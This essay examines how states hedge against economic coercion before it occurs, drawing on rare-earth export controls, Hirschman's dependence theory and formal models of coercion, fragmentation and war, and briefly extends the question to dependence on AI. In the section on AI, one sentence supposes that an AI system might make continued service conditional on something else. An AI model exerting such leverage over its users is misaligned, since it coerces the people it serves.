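# Preemptive de-risking: how states hedge against economic coercion before it happens, and whether people would do the same with AI

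## What it means to hedge against coercion before it happens

Preemptive de-risking is the practice of reducing dependence on a foreign supplier or market before the government that controls it can use that dependence for coercion. A state that de-risks cuts back on selected goods or services and keeps trading in the rest. It may pay a second supplier, stockpile goods or subsidise a factory that private investors would not have built. It bears these costs now to guard against a loss that may never come, so it has to decide whether to act on a danger it foresees or wait until an incident demonstrates it. Which of these governments usually do is also relevant to newer dependences, including the one on artificial intelligence (AI).

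Rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors, wind turbines and guided missiles, show how a supplier can use other countries' dependence to make demands. International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), a newsletter article, put China's share of world output at about 60 per cent for mining the rare earths that go into magnets, 91 per cent for refining them and 94 per cent for the finished sintered magnets. On those figures, roughly three quarters of the ore that other countries mine must go to China for refining.

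In April 2025 China's government put seven heavy rare earths under export licences. It set no formal quota and declared no embargo, but shipments fell sharply while officials processed applications, and Western carmakers, who kept very small stocks, were affected at once, according to The Business Times' *The rare-earth game*. A new American export rule, the "Affiliates Rule", took effect on 29 September, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). It extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own half or more. On 9 October China responded with far wider controls, covering even foreign-made products with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend its rule for a year "in return for" a delay of the Chinese controls, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *United States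 and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*. The delay may not have been the only reason for the suspension, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) also lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients as part of the deal.

China's government can still restrict rare earth exports. The White House had announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, but the April licensing requirements still apply, and in November 2026 China extended the pause on the October rules by only two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A month earlier, a commerce ministry spokesman had said that China would keep facilitating licences for Europe and hoped Europe would reciprocate in certain licence cases involving Chinese entities, according to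 Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The statement was mild, but China hardly needs to make explicit threats when its government must approve the shipments.

### Coercion, dependence and chokepoints

*Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman, 2023) follows the political scientist Daniel Drezner in defining economic coercion as a government's threat or act to disrupt exchange with another state unless that state gives in to "an articulated demand". Requiring an articulated demand excludes some important cases. When South Korea approved an American missile-defence battery in 2016, Chinese authorities closed about 90 per cent of the Korean-owned Lotte supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. Economic coercion here therefore means threatening to cut or alter trade, finance or technology in order to change another government's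 or firm's behaviour, whether or not anybody states the demand.

A country gains influence over a trading partner to the extent that the partner would find it hard to do without the trade or to replace it, so a large volume of trade is not enough by itself. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Germany's pressure on its smaller neighbours before the war as his example. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, separates two mechanisms in Hirschman's book. Through the "influence effect", a dominant state arranges its trade so that a break would hurt its partners more than itself. Through the "supply effect", a state stockpiles and shifts its purchases to reliable partners so that others have less influence over it, and hedging means doing this before any coercion happens.

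Hirschman also wanted to measure the danger. Adam Smith had thought it would vanish under free trade, because commerce would run "in a great number of small channels" and no one would need to fear the closing of any single one. Hirschman doubted that trade would spread itself so evenly, and as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, recount, he devised a measure of concentration that became the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In its present form one squares each supplier's share and adds up the squares:

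H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' shares. Four suppliers with a quarter each give 0.25, and a single supplier gives 1. If a country bought refined rare earths in proportion to world output, China's 91 per cent share alone would contribute about 0.83. But the index doesn't measure how hard each supplier is to replace, which was Hirschman's main point. A country may buy all its wheat from one neighbour and be able to switch within a season, while losing the supplier of a much smaller share of a specialised chemical could stop its factories if nobody else can make up the shortfall.

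Farrell and Newman (2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Banks, firms and internet companies that join a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because doing so brings more customers and lower costs. Over time most traffic runs through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can read what passes through it (which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a state's position in the network. A state can also use this advantage against third parties. Many of the sanctions on Iran that the United States restored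 in 2018, for example, applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in America.

To coerce others through a network, a state needs both control over its hubs and domestic institutions that let it use that control. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could gather information from the internet's hubs but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be shut out of them. The older school of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as new hubs emerged. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, because a rival must persuade many users to move together. The evidence since then is mixed. Eichengreen counts some 1,700 banks taking part directly or indirectly in China's alternative payment system and considers it a serious competitor, whereas Turner Ruggi, in an essay on responses to economic coercion, judges that the Chinese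 and Russian alternatives to SWIFT have both struggled.

A chokepoint is a good, service or network position that one party controls and others cannot quickly replace. Rare-earth refining and SWIFT both qualify, but for different reasons. Refined rare earths are no more useful to a buyer when other countries also buy them from China, so a state with enough money and time can in principle build its own refinery. SWIFT is useful because so many banks use it, so a state that wants to replace it also has to get other countries' banks to join the alternative.

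Governments use several terms for policies that reduce their exposure to coercion. Decoupling goes further than de-risking because it means ending or sharply reducing economic ties with a country in general. Self-reliance is China's aim of producing critical technologies at home. Strategic autonomy, the European Union's term, is the aim of being able to act without depending on others in critical fields, which still allows a good deal of trade. Friend-shoring means moving supply chains to countries that a government regards as political allies. A single subsidy for a chip factory can serve all of these, so a policy's label shows little about how much dependence it will remove.

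### Five ways to hedge

The simplest hedge is a second supplier, which protects the buyer if the first refuses to sell. If another supplier has spare capacity, arranging this takes little longer than signing a contract and shipping the goods. Otherwise, the buyer has to wait for someone to build that capacity, which geology may prevent. Ruggi mentions cobalt, on which the Democratic Republic of the Congo has a near-monopoly. A country that depends on one customer can likewise find other buyers, as Australia did after China restricted its wine, beef and other goods in 2020.

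A stockpile protects against earthquakes and strikes as well as embargoes, but only until it runs out. A state can fill one as fast as it can buy more than it currently uses, but it must do so while the supplier is still selling, and it cannot store a service such as payment messaging. A stockpile mainly gives a state time to build a substitute. Suppose the substitute takes L months to build, the stockpile covers S months of normal use, and the state began building E months before the cut-off. The shortage then lasts L − S − E months, or does not occur if the result is zero or less. If the substitute takes five years to build and the state has a six-month stockpile and no head start, the shortage lasts four and a half years, though a larger stockpile or an earlier start would shorten it.

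Building domestic capacity removes the dependence on a foreign supplier, though accidents at home can still disrupt supply. It is usually the slow and expensive choice. Ruggi notes that bringing production home has proved prohibitively costly in competitive world markets and annoys allies, who see it as protectionism.

Buying from allies spreads the cost. The switch can be quick if the ally already has spare capacity, but otherwise the buyer must again wait for a plant to be built. The protection also lasts only while the ally stays friendly. Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, has come under American economic pressure for refusing President Trump's trade demands and is now looking for other customers. A government that had moved its supply chains from a rival to an ally could face the same kind of pressure from that ally.

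Counter-leverage, the last of the five, means making the other side depend on you. It protects only against deliberate coercion, by threatening retaliation, and if the threat fails, it doesn't keep factories running. Few states can create it when they need it. Eichengreen points out that Trump's leverage came from a large market and a technological lead that he inherited. States that already have leverage can use it quickly, as China did when its October controls followed the American rule by ten days. From China's perspective, the rare-earth episode is a successful use of counter-leverage against American export controls. Reynolds and Goodman are sceptical that smaller states can defend themselves this way, since retaliation hurts the retaliator's own firms and an escalating threat soon stops being believable. They prefer "denial", measures that make coercion unlikely to work. Small states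 might still act together. Ruggi cites work by Victor Cha suggesting that many of the countries China has coerced could jointly threaten to use chokepoints of their own.

### Dating a hedge

To find out whether states hedge in advance, one has to know what had already happened when they began. Four trigger levels make the cases comparable:

- **Level 0:** nobody has yet suffered coercion of this kind.
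- **Level 1:** the supplier has coerced others. The freezing of Russia's dollar reserves in 2022 gave governments that feared the same treatment a reason to look for other ways of holding assets and making payments, as Eichengreen argues. A reason is not yet a step, however.
- **Level 2:** the supplier, or the customer, has threatened the state itself or partly cut it off, as China did to Australia.
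- **Level 3:** the supplier has cut the state off completely. Before Pearl Harbor the United States had stopped all oil exports to Japan. On a common reading that Ruggi repeats, the Japanese government then set out to conquer oil fields in Malaya and the East Indies, and attacked the American fleet to clear the way.

Steps at levels 0 and 1 are hedges, costly moves that a state makes before the supplier has used the dependence against it. Steps at levels 2 and 3 are reactions, and by level 3 the state can only smuggle, submit, use force, or wait a long time for a substitute.

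How many cases fall at level 0 depends on what counts as coercion "of this kind". According to Eichengreen, Italy left China's Belt and Road investment scheme in 2023 because it was uneasy about financial dependence. That may be level 0 if only financial pressure on members of the scheme counts, but it is at least level 1 if any Chinese economic coercion counts, since Reynolds and Goodman describe eight targets from 2010 onwards. The wider reading is safer, because officials who see a country use trade in fish or wine to punish another can infer that it might use loans the same way.

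A second difficulty is that one programme can both respond to past coercion and guard against future coercion. Western rare-earth projects begun after April 2025 are a reaction to the licensing restrictions and also a precaution against a full embargo, which has not come. A programme can also have motives unrelated to coercion. The American Inflation Reduction Act supports domestic electric-car production, and it would have had supporters even without any fear of China. A workable rule is to classify each step by the worst thing the supplier had done to the state by the time the state committed the money, and to treat a later expansion as a new decision.

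Funding matters because governments announce more hedges than they fund, and fund more than they achieve. An announced hedge is a speech, a strategy or a target. A funded hedge has a budget or a signed contract. An achieved hedge has measurably reduced dependence, such as by lowering the import share or shortening the time needed to replace the supplier. For rare earths, the gap between funding and achievement is large. Western governments have committed billions of dollars since April 2025, but Global Rift reports an International Energy Agency estimate that all projects planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of world magnet demand by 2035. The Business Times article suggests that new mines elsewhere are unprofitable as long as China keeps selling. So while China does not act on its threat to cut off supply, low prices discourage the investment needed to reduce dependence on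 it.

Late hedging sometimes works. When China cut rare-earth exports through quotas in 2010, prices surged, but manufacturers then redesigned products and found other sources, and prices returned to normal. Reynolds and Goodman conclude from their eight cases that Chinese coercion has a poor record of achieving its immediate aims and did no serious macroeconomic damage to any target. This is decent evidence that a state can often wait until coercion begins before hedging. The evidence applies poorly to goods with few other sources, because in cases such as Australia's, China was refusing to buy, and the target needed only to find new customers.

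### The two forms of the AI question

With AI, the question of hedging in advance comes in two forms. The first is familiar from other traded goods, in that a foreign government controls the models, or the chips that run them, and can withdraw them. The Biden administration drew up a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI technology, which Clayton and colleagues cite as an attempt to use AI exports as leverage for concessions. A withdrawal actually happened in June 2026, when two American AI models were cut off. All five tools have some counterpart in AI. For instance, a government can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, so that the supplier cannot switch it off.

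The other form is dependence on AI systems themselves, whoever owns them. A hospital, a ministry or a household hands a task to AI, people stop practising it, and after some years nobody there can do it unaided. This can happen without a hostile government, and it becomes coercion only if a company, or conceivably an AI system, makes continued service conditional on something else. But the users already have the weakness Hirschman described, because they would find the service very hard to replace. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers prevents anyone abroad from cutting off its access, but if its staff can no longer do the work themselves, it depends on AI as much as it did before.

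## Models of when hedging in advance pays

A hedge has a definite cost, while its benefit depends on events that may never happen. To compare the two, a government needs rough values for four quantities: the probability p that the supplier cuts the country off during the hedge's lifetime, the damage D that the hedge would then prevent, the value C of the concessions that the supplier could otherwise extract by threat alone, and the cost K of the hedge. The hedge pays if

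p × D + C > K

Suppose, using invented numbers, a country can build a refinery for $2 billion and run it for ten years. Officials put the chance of a cut-off in that time at 10 per cent, and the refinery would reduce the damage from one by $15 billion. The expected saving is $1.5 billion, which is less than the refinery costs, so it isn't worth building. Now suppose the supplier could also use the possibility of a cut-off to win concessions worth $100 million a year, such as a dropped trade complaint, and the refinery would prevent this. The benefit rises to $2.5 billion and the refinery is worth building. Counting the concessions lowers the break-even probability of a cut-off from about 13 per cent to about 7 per cent.

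Concessions are easy to leave out of estimates of exposure, because trade continues when a threat works. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, point out that the most powerful threats are never carried out if the targets comply. A government that estimated its exposure only from past cut-offs would therefore miss the cases in which the supplier had the most influence.

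Even a hedge that passes this test need not begin at once. A government may prefer to wait for a sign of trouble, such as a new export-licensing law, and spend the money only if the sign comes. In the earlier formula for the length of a shortage, the head start is then the warning time, W months. With a stockpile of S months and a lead time (the time needed to build a working substitute) of L months, waiting is safe only if

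W + S ≥ L

A government with a six-month stockpile and three months of warning can safely wait if another supplier has spare capacity and can start deliveries within four months. If the only substitute takes five years to build, as in the earlier example, the warning shortens the shortage only from 54 months to 51, and the government would need a 57-month stockpile to avoid a shortage. Where waiting is safe, it also saves money, because the government pays for the hedge only if the warning comes. If the chance of a warning is one in five, the expected cost of a $2 billion hedge falls to $400 million.

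Three months may be a generous assumption. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 came ten days after the American rule that prompted them. Warnings can also be false, and a government that started building after every hostile speech would lose most of the savings from waiting. So the case for acting before any warning is strongest for goods that are hard to store and have long lead times.

### Threats against a target that can prepare

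In the break-even formula the value of the concessions is simply given. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive it from a game between one dominant power and many other countries. Their main example is finance. Banks in each country combine a global service, such as payments, which the dominant power controls, with a home-grown alternative. The game has three stages:

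1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions on its own firms, and cannot change them later.
2. The dominant power makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank must hand over money or some other concession and change which services it buys, or lose access to the global service. The bank accepts or refuses.
3. Production and consumption take place.

A bank accepts the dominant power's demand if V − T ≥ V°, where V is what it earns with access, T is the cost of the concession and V° is what it would earn without access. The dominant power therefore raises its demand until the bank is only just willing to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns 100 with access and 60 without. The dominant power can take 40, and the bank keeps 60. Because the bank accepts, the dominant power never has to carry out its threat to cut off access, and the bank's whole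 loss is the concession.

The banks' government moves first and can foresee that its banks will end up with whatever they could have earned without access, so it tries to raise that amount. Suppose it makes them use the home system more. Their earnings with access fall from 100 to 95, because the global service is better, but their earnings without access rise from 60 to 75. The dominant power can now take only 20. The country is less productive but ends up better off, with 75 instead of 60.

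Economies of scale make the global system attractive and the home system a poor substitute. As with SWIFT, each bank that joins the global service makes it more useful to the others. As banks move over, the home system shrinks and becomes less useful to anyone who may need it later. No single bank takes this into account, since its own choice hardly changes the size of either system. The dominant power does, and in the model it uses some of its leverage to draw banks further from their home systems, which increases what it can demand. Clayton and colleagues see the same problem in Paul Krugman's theory of trade, in which countries gain by specialising and producing at scale. The industries a country gave up to specialise are the ones it would need after a cut-off.

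In the finance example, each country does best by subsidising the home system and prohibiting the foreign one. The subsidy would be worthwhile even without foreign threats, because domestic banks benefit from one another's use of the home system. In the model, the prohibition serves only to counter coercion, since a small country facing no demands from a dominant power would neither tax nor subsidise the global service. Both measures can count as anti-coercion policy, meaning subsidies, restrictions or stockpiles meant to weaken a foreign power's future threats. But because a subsidy for a home industry can have another purpose, it is weak evidence that a government fears coercion.

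A total ban is an extreme result of a simple model, and if every country imposed one, the world economy would fragment, leaving them all worse off. The more general version of the model supports intervention in fewer cases. If a government's measures cannot change prices or make home suppliers more productive, its best policy is to do nothing, because it cannot improve what its firms could earn without access. Hedging is worthwhile in sectors where scale matters or where many other industries depend on the input.

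The dominant power can also reduce the incentive to hedge by credibly committing to take only a small share of what foreign firms earn. Other countries then keep using its network, and it collects more than if they had all left. Clayton and colleagues suggest that governments are now expanding their economic security policies partly because this restraint has weakened under Presidents Xi and Trump. That explanation fits the model, but the paper doesn't test it against others.

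### How power rises with market share

Clayton and colleagues define a dominant power's hold over a country as the logarithm of what its firms earn with access minus the logarithm of what they would earn without it. The main ingredient is how much more the country would pay for foreign inputs after a cut-off. Let w be the supplier's share of the country's spending on foreign inputs of one kind, and e the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign suppliers when relative prices change. If e is constant and greater than one, the cost of the foreign inputs is multiplied by (1/(1 − w)) raised to the power 1/(e − 1). In logarithms, the rise is

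−ln(1 − w)/(e − 1)

The share w refers only to foreign inputs, so a country that makes most of a good at home may be in little danger even if one supplier provides nearly all its imports. The table applies the formula with the elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use for goods and for finance.

| Supplier's share of foreign inputs | −ln(1 − w) | Cost multiplied by, goods (e = 6) | Cost multiplied by, finance (e = 1.78) |
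|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 85% | 1.90 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Reducing the share from 95 to 85 per cent lowers the middle figure by 1.10, and the next 35 percentage points lower it by only 1.20. The formula for a single group of foreign inputs is therefore very steep near full control, so each percentage point an alternative supplier gains is most valuable while that supplier is still small.

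Firms would turn to domestic providers rather than pay 47 times the old price for financial services. The paper's full measure of power allows for this, and for each sector's importance to the economy. Suppose finance makes up 5 per cent of a country's spending on inputs, and foreigners provide a fifth of those financial services. With the paper's parameters, losing a supplier that controls 95 per cent of the foreign part would reduce firms' profits by about 17 per cent. The loss would be about 10 per cent if the supplier controlled 85 per cent, and under 4 per cent if it controlled half. The effect on the whole economy is smaller. If profits are a fifth of national income, as those parameters can imply, even the 17 per cent loss comes to about 3 per cent of national income.

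Applying the measure to 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues find that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all Chinese power comes from manufacturing. Chinese finance matters much only in Singapore, a financial centre with close ties to China. Both countries also have more power over nearby countries, such as Mexico for the United States and Vietnam for China. American power rises considerably if allies join the threat, because the United States and its allies together often provide more than 80 or 90 per cent of a country's foreign financial services.

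The coalition figures depend on the whole euro area, Japan, South Korea and others all cutting off the target together. If one large ally refused, the target would have an alternative where alternatives are most valuable. The Chinese figures combine all goods and non-financial services into one sector, which Clayton and colleagues acknowledge may hide narrower chokepoints such as rare earths.

In their magazine article, Clayton and colleagues conclude that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coercion if an alternative provider has a market share of 10 per cent. They cite Russia's payment system as an example. As a rough check, firms in the invented economy above lose about 26 per cent of their profits in a cut-off when the alternative supplies 1 per cent of foreign finance, about 13 per cent when it supplies 10 per cent, and about 9 per cent when it supplies 20 per cent. The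 early gains are the largest, but a government whose firms would lose 13 per cent of their profits might still concede a good deal. The calculation assumes that the alternative provider can take on new customers without raising its prices, which is more plausible when one country switches than when twenty do.

The same mathematics can help a government decide which dependence to reduce. Suppose the dominant power controls 90 per cent of a country's foreign finance and 30 per cent of its foreign goods. In a simplified version of the formula, each dollar of spending moved away from its finance reduces its power about 45 times as much as a dollar moved away from its goods. This supports de-risking in a few sectors over decoupling. But the formula measures only the benefit of moving a dollar, and the cost may be much higher in one sector than in another. A new payment network, for example, could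 need years of subsidy before it attracts 1 per cent of the market.

### Which disputes and which industries to prepare for

In the finance model the dominant power takes as much as it can, whatever it wants. How far the two governments disagree may also matter. Becko and O'Connor, in *Strategic Resilience*, consider a small country facing a larger trading partner that uses tariffs both to get better prices and as a carrot or stick for concessions outside trade. Before any dispute, the small country can subsidise capital, meaning factories and equipment. Its best policy varies with how far the two countries' preferences over the concession differ:

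- If they agree, differ slightly or differ very strongly, the small country uses subsidies only to improve its terms of trade over time, that is, the prices of its exports relative to its imports.
- If the difference is moderately low, it subsidises the kinds of capital that would be useful if trade stopped altogether.
- If the difference is moderately high, it does both and adds subsidies that worsen its own terms of trade when the larger country manipulates prices. This is economically costly but prevents coercion over the concession. In the economists' phrase, the small country "protects its sovereignty".

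The most expensive hedge is therefore worthwhile when a government disagrees moderately with the larger power. This is probably because a government that nearly agrees loses little by giving way, while one that disagrees very strongly would hold out even without preparing. If so, a worse relationship does not always call for more hedging. Becko describes a companion paper with O'Connor, *Strategic (Dis)Integration*, about how a country can develop industries and trading relationships today to strengthen its position in later conflicts, both by defending itself and by gaining leverage of its own.

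Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, explains why private firms would hedge too little on their own. In his model, two countries bargain over a prize and enter a conflict if they fail to agree. The less a country would lose in a conflict, the less it has to concede to avoid one. This resilience depends largely on private firms' investment decisions, such as where to build chip factories. A firm earns the ordinary return on its factory but nothing from the better bargain its government strikes, so it invests less in resilience than would be best for the country.

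Kooi concludes from this that government subsidies should favour the equipment whose price would rise most in a conflict, because an extra unit of it would then do the most good. This rule favours flexible equipment. A terminal for shipped gas may be a better investment than a pipeline, since the terminal's owner can switch suppliers. In his model, tariffs are a poor way to protect home factories because the government can subsidise the factories directly. Trade policy can still be used to buy more from friendly countries in peacetime so that their firms expand. An American government worried about Taiwan could encourage imports of South Korean chips, and South Korea would then have more capacity if war broke out. Friend-shoring would achieve this only through actual orders, so a list of trusted suppliers would not be enough.

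Kooi simulates a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In one version, trade among all three collapses, and in the other only trade between the United States and Taiwan does. In the second version, extra American investment is most valuable in semiconductors, partly because Taiwan supplies a large share of American chip imports and partly because other goods are poor substitutes for chips. Kooi also finds that the marginal value of reshoring (bringing production back home) in the most exposed sectors rose more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017, as China grew and trade expanded.

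The fivefold figure is the increase in the value of slightly more domestic capacity if this particular conflict occurs. It doesn't include the probability of war, and if the value started low, reshoring may still be too expensive after a fivefold rise. But the figure suggests that the reasons to hedge grew gradually over two decades. The American government passed the CHIPS Act, its main programme for bringing chip factories home, only after the pandemic had disrupted supplies. That timing is consistent with a government that reacts more readily to shortages than to slowly rising exposure, though the rise of China may also have changed the government's view.

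### Setting a target for home production

A government that decides to hedge must then choose how much production to secure and how. Many governments already have numerical targets. The European Union wants domestic factories to be able to meet at least 40 per cent of its annual needs for net-zero technologies by 2030. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, proposes reaching such targets by adapting the investor Warren Buffett's 2003 idea for balancing American trade.

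In the simplest version, importers must surrender one certificate for each unit they bring in, and exporters receive one for each unit they sell abroad. Suppose a country consumes 100 units and wants to produce at least 80. Its government auctions 20 extra certificates. If exporters sell 30 units, importers can buy at most 50, so home production is at least 100 − 50 + 30 = 80. If exports fall to 10, imports can be at most 30, and home production is still at least 80. The price of a certificate acts like a tariff on imports and a subsidy for exports. If a foreign government secretly subsidises its own producers, the certificate price rises and home production still meets the target, provided customs officials count imports and exports correctly.

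In Kranz's example with two countries, certificates meet the target while both countries continue to trade every product. If the countries set tariffs and export subsidies without coordinating, at most half of the products cross the border. Kranz also asks how high a target must be to prevent coercion. That depends on which shortages would cause political trouble in each country, how reliable other suppliers are, how much the two countries depend on each other, and how strongly each resists giving in to threats. Kranz then looks for the target that prevents coercion while restricting trade as little as possible.

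However, a target for total production can leave serious gaps. In the two-country example with a target of 80 per cent, the first country makes only 40 per cent of the products, but enough of each to supply both markets. It would lose the other 60 per cent after a cut-off. Its main protection is counter-leverage, since its rival would also lose products. Kranz's general version can give more weight to critical goods and reliable suppliers, so a government could correct this if it knew which goods were critical. The guarantee also requires that the country could meet the target without trade, which is impossible for a mineral it does not have.

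### Foresight and other doubtful assumptions

All of these models describe what a government should do if it sees the danger coming. The Clayton game has no uncertainty, so every government knows that the dominant power will make demands and can predict how its own policy will change them. In the bank example, the case for hedging depends heavily on this certainty. If there were only a one-in-four chance that the dominant power would ever make its demand, the country could expect to keep 100 less a quarter of 40, or 90, without the hedge. With the hedge, it could expect 95 less a quarter of 20, also 90. The hedge would likewise break even if the demand were certain but took only a quarter of what the dominant power could extract. If the chance of a demand were lower than one in four, the hedge would lose money.

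A second doubtful assumption is that governments cannot change policy after the threat. Clayton and colleagues justify it by saying that a country can't build a financial system in the medium run once it has lost access. This is reasonable for payment networks and refineries, but for a commodity with several sellers, the assumption rules out late hedging that might have worked. The measure of power, by contrast, assumes that firms adjust fully to the loss, so it understates the initial damage to businesses such as the carmakers that held very small stocks of rare earths in 2025. Clayton and colleagues recommend several extensions, including one that accounts for the time needed to build a substitute.

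The elasticity of substitution is also uncertain, especially in finance. The value of 1.78 is an average of earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. At a 95 per cent share, the logarithmic rise in cost would be 5.0 with the lower estimate and 2.5 with the higher one. Power rises steeply near full control with either estimate, but the estimated size of American financial power depends on which one is used.

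The Clayton model also assumes that only the dominant power can make threats, but in the rare-earth dispute both China and the United States made them. A supplier that expects retaliation may demand less, which makes hedging less urgent. A threat to cut off a single small bank is believable because doing so would barely hurt the dominant power, whereas cutting off a whole country would also hurt the supplier's own exporters.

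Whether hedging happens at all depends most on the assumption about foresight. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), the same economists, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, study a dominant power that pressures firms directly. Suppose it wants companies in a small European country to stop using equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. Each company considers only its own costs when it gives in, but each one that leaves makes the equipment less useful to the rest, who then give in more easily. A government that foresaw this could subsidise the equipment in advance, but in this version of the model the government does nothing. The economists call that assumption "not innocuous" because it excludes anti-coercion policy from the start. One of their two models thus assumes complete foresight and the other assumes no preparation by the government, while real governments presumably fall in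 between.

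## What early hedging costs, and how rivals respond

The break-even formula used a fixed chance of a cut-off, but the supplier may respond to a hedge in ways that change that chance. Suppose the $2 billion refinery would reduce the damage from a cut-off from $20 billion to $5 billion. If the chance of a cut-off stays at 10 per cent, the expected saving is $1.5 billion. If the supplier stops making threats that it expects to fail, and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the saving rises to $1.75 billion. If the supplier decides to act while it still has leverage, and the chance doubles to 20 per cent, the saving falls to $1 billion. An added risk of war would matter far more, because one extra percentage point of risk of a war that costs $500 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, two and a half times the price of the refinery.

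### Why general hedging leaves every country poorer

Hedging can also be costly when nobody retaliates. In the bank example, a bank earned 100 with the dominant power's global service and 60 without it, so the dominant power could demand 40 and leave the bank with 60. Suppose the bank's government bans the global service and subsidises the home system, which grows until the bank earns 80. The government prefers this to 60. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, every government makes the same choice, because the dominant power would take the whole gain from the global service and any use of that service shrinks the home system. They all decouple completely, so the dominant power loses its customers and collects nothing.

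If nobody had feared coercion, each bank would have kept using the global service and earned 100. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that every country would be better off with neither coercion nor hedging. But an agreement among governments not to hedge wouldn't help by itself, because the dominant power could still make demands and each bank would be back at 60.

Each government also ignores the harm its hedging does abroad. When one country's banks leave a payment network, the network becomes less useful to everyone who stays, which gives other governments more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this cycle a "fragmentation doom loop". A milder form of the problem exists even without coercion. Governments subsidise only their home systems, because most of the benefit from a larger global network goes to foreigners. A global planner would subsidise the global service as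 well.

Outside this simple model, fragmentation does not have to be complete. Because power rises so steeply near full control, Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become much more secure with little overall fragmentation.

### A promise not to coerce

A dominant power whose reputation drives away all its customers would do better if it could promise to take less. Suppose it promised to take only 10 per cent of the 100 a bank earns with access. The bank would keep 90, more than the 80 it could earn under a ban, so its government would let it stay, and the dominant power would collect 10 instead of nothing. Because its income would then be a share of what banks earn with access, the dominant power would also no longer gain by weakening their home systems.

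Clayton and colleagues suggest that institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization may work this way, by limiting what powerful countries can do. On this view, the rules-based order has served American power, and the United States gains even from rules that bind only itself. Economists more often treat such institutions as serving the general good.

The proof assumes that the dominant power keeps its promise, but a real one would be tempted to break it. The temptation is greatest once the promise has worked, because other countries have then let their home systems shrink. Suppose that rebuilding them takes five years. A dominant power that broke its word could collect 40 a year instead of 10 during that time, a gain of 150 in total. It would then lose 10 a year, so the losses would take fifteen years to cancel the gain. A president with four years in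 office might therefore break the promise. This makes a promise of restraint least believable for goods whose substitutes take longest to build, which are also the goods for which early hedging matters most.

Clayton and colleagues add that finance and information technology, where scale is especially important, have probably grown as a share of the world economy, which would increase the reward for breaking such a promise. Short truces, such as the pause in China's rare-earth rules, can hardly reassure a company deciding whether to spend years building a refinery.

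### How cutting trade can make war more likely

The dominant power in this model can cut off a service, but it never goes to war. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) adds that possibility. In its model, two countries have a dispute, whatever the cause, and fight if talks fail. A country's opportunity cost of war is the share of its consumption that it would lose by fighting. More trade between them raises this cost, because war would make imports more expensive and close export markets. Each leader also has reasons to fear or welcome war, such as prestige, that the other leader cannot observe.

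In the talks, each leader announces how costly a war would be, and whoever announces the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference. Both leaders therefore have a reason to understate their costs. But if the two announcements together imply that the countries would lose nothing by fighting, the talks collapse. So war can break out even though both leaders know that peace is better for the two countries combined. If a and b are the two opportunity costs, then

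chance of a peaceful settlement = ((a + b) ÷ η)², up to a maximum of 1

expected concession by the first country = (a − b) ÷ 2

where η measures how widely the leaders' private valuations can vary. The concession depends on the difference between the two costs, whereas the chance of peace depends on their sum.

Suppose each country's cost is 14.4 per cent of consumption and η is 28.8, so peace is certain. If the first country reduces only its own cost, by 0.4 percentage points, it can expect a concession worth 0.2 per cent of consumption, but the chance of peace falls to about 97 per cent. If its policy reduces each country's cost by 0.2 points, the chance of peace also falls to about 97 per cent, and the first country gains no concession. Tariffs tend to reduce both costs, because they also make the rival less dependent on sales to the country imposing them.

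Mayer and colleagues apply the model to the United States and China, using trade data from 1995 to 2020 and a scenario of conventional war that reduces output by 13 per cent. The estimated cost of such a war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of consumption, of which about 1.3 points came from lost trade. In the model, China was making concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption in the mid-1990s to keep the peace. These concessions shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, and had disappeared by 2015.

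In the main policy scenario, which starts in 2018, tariffs raise the cost of selling Chinese goods in the United States by 25 per cent, and those sales fall to about a third of their former value. The chance that a dispute ends peacefully falls from 100 to about 97 per cent, while the expected concession hardly changes. This fall is per dispute, not per year. If the chance started at 70 per cent, the formula implies that the same fall in dependence would lower it by only about 2 points.

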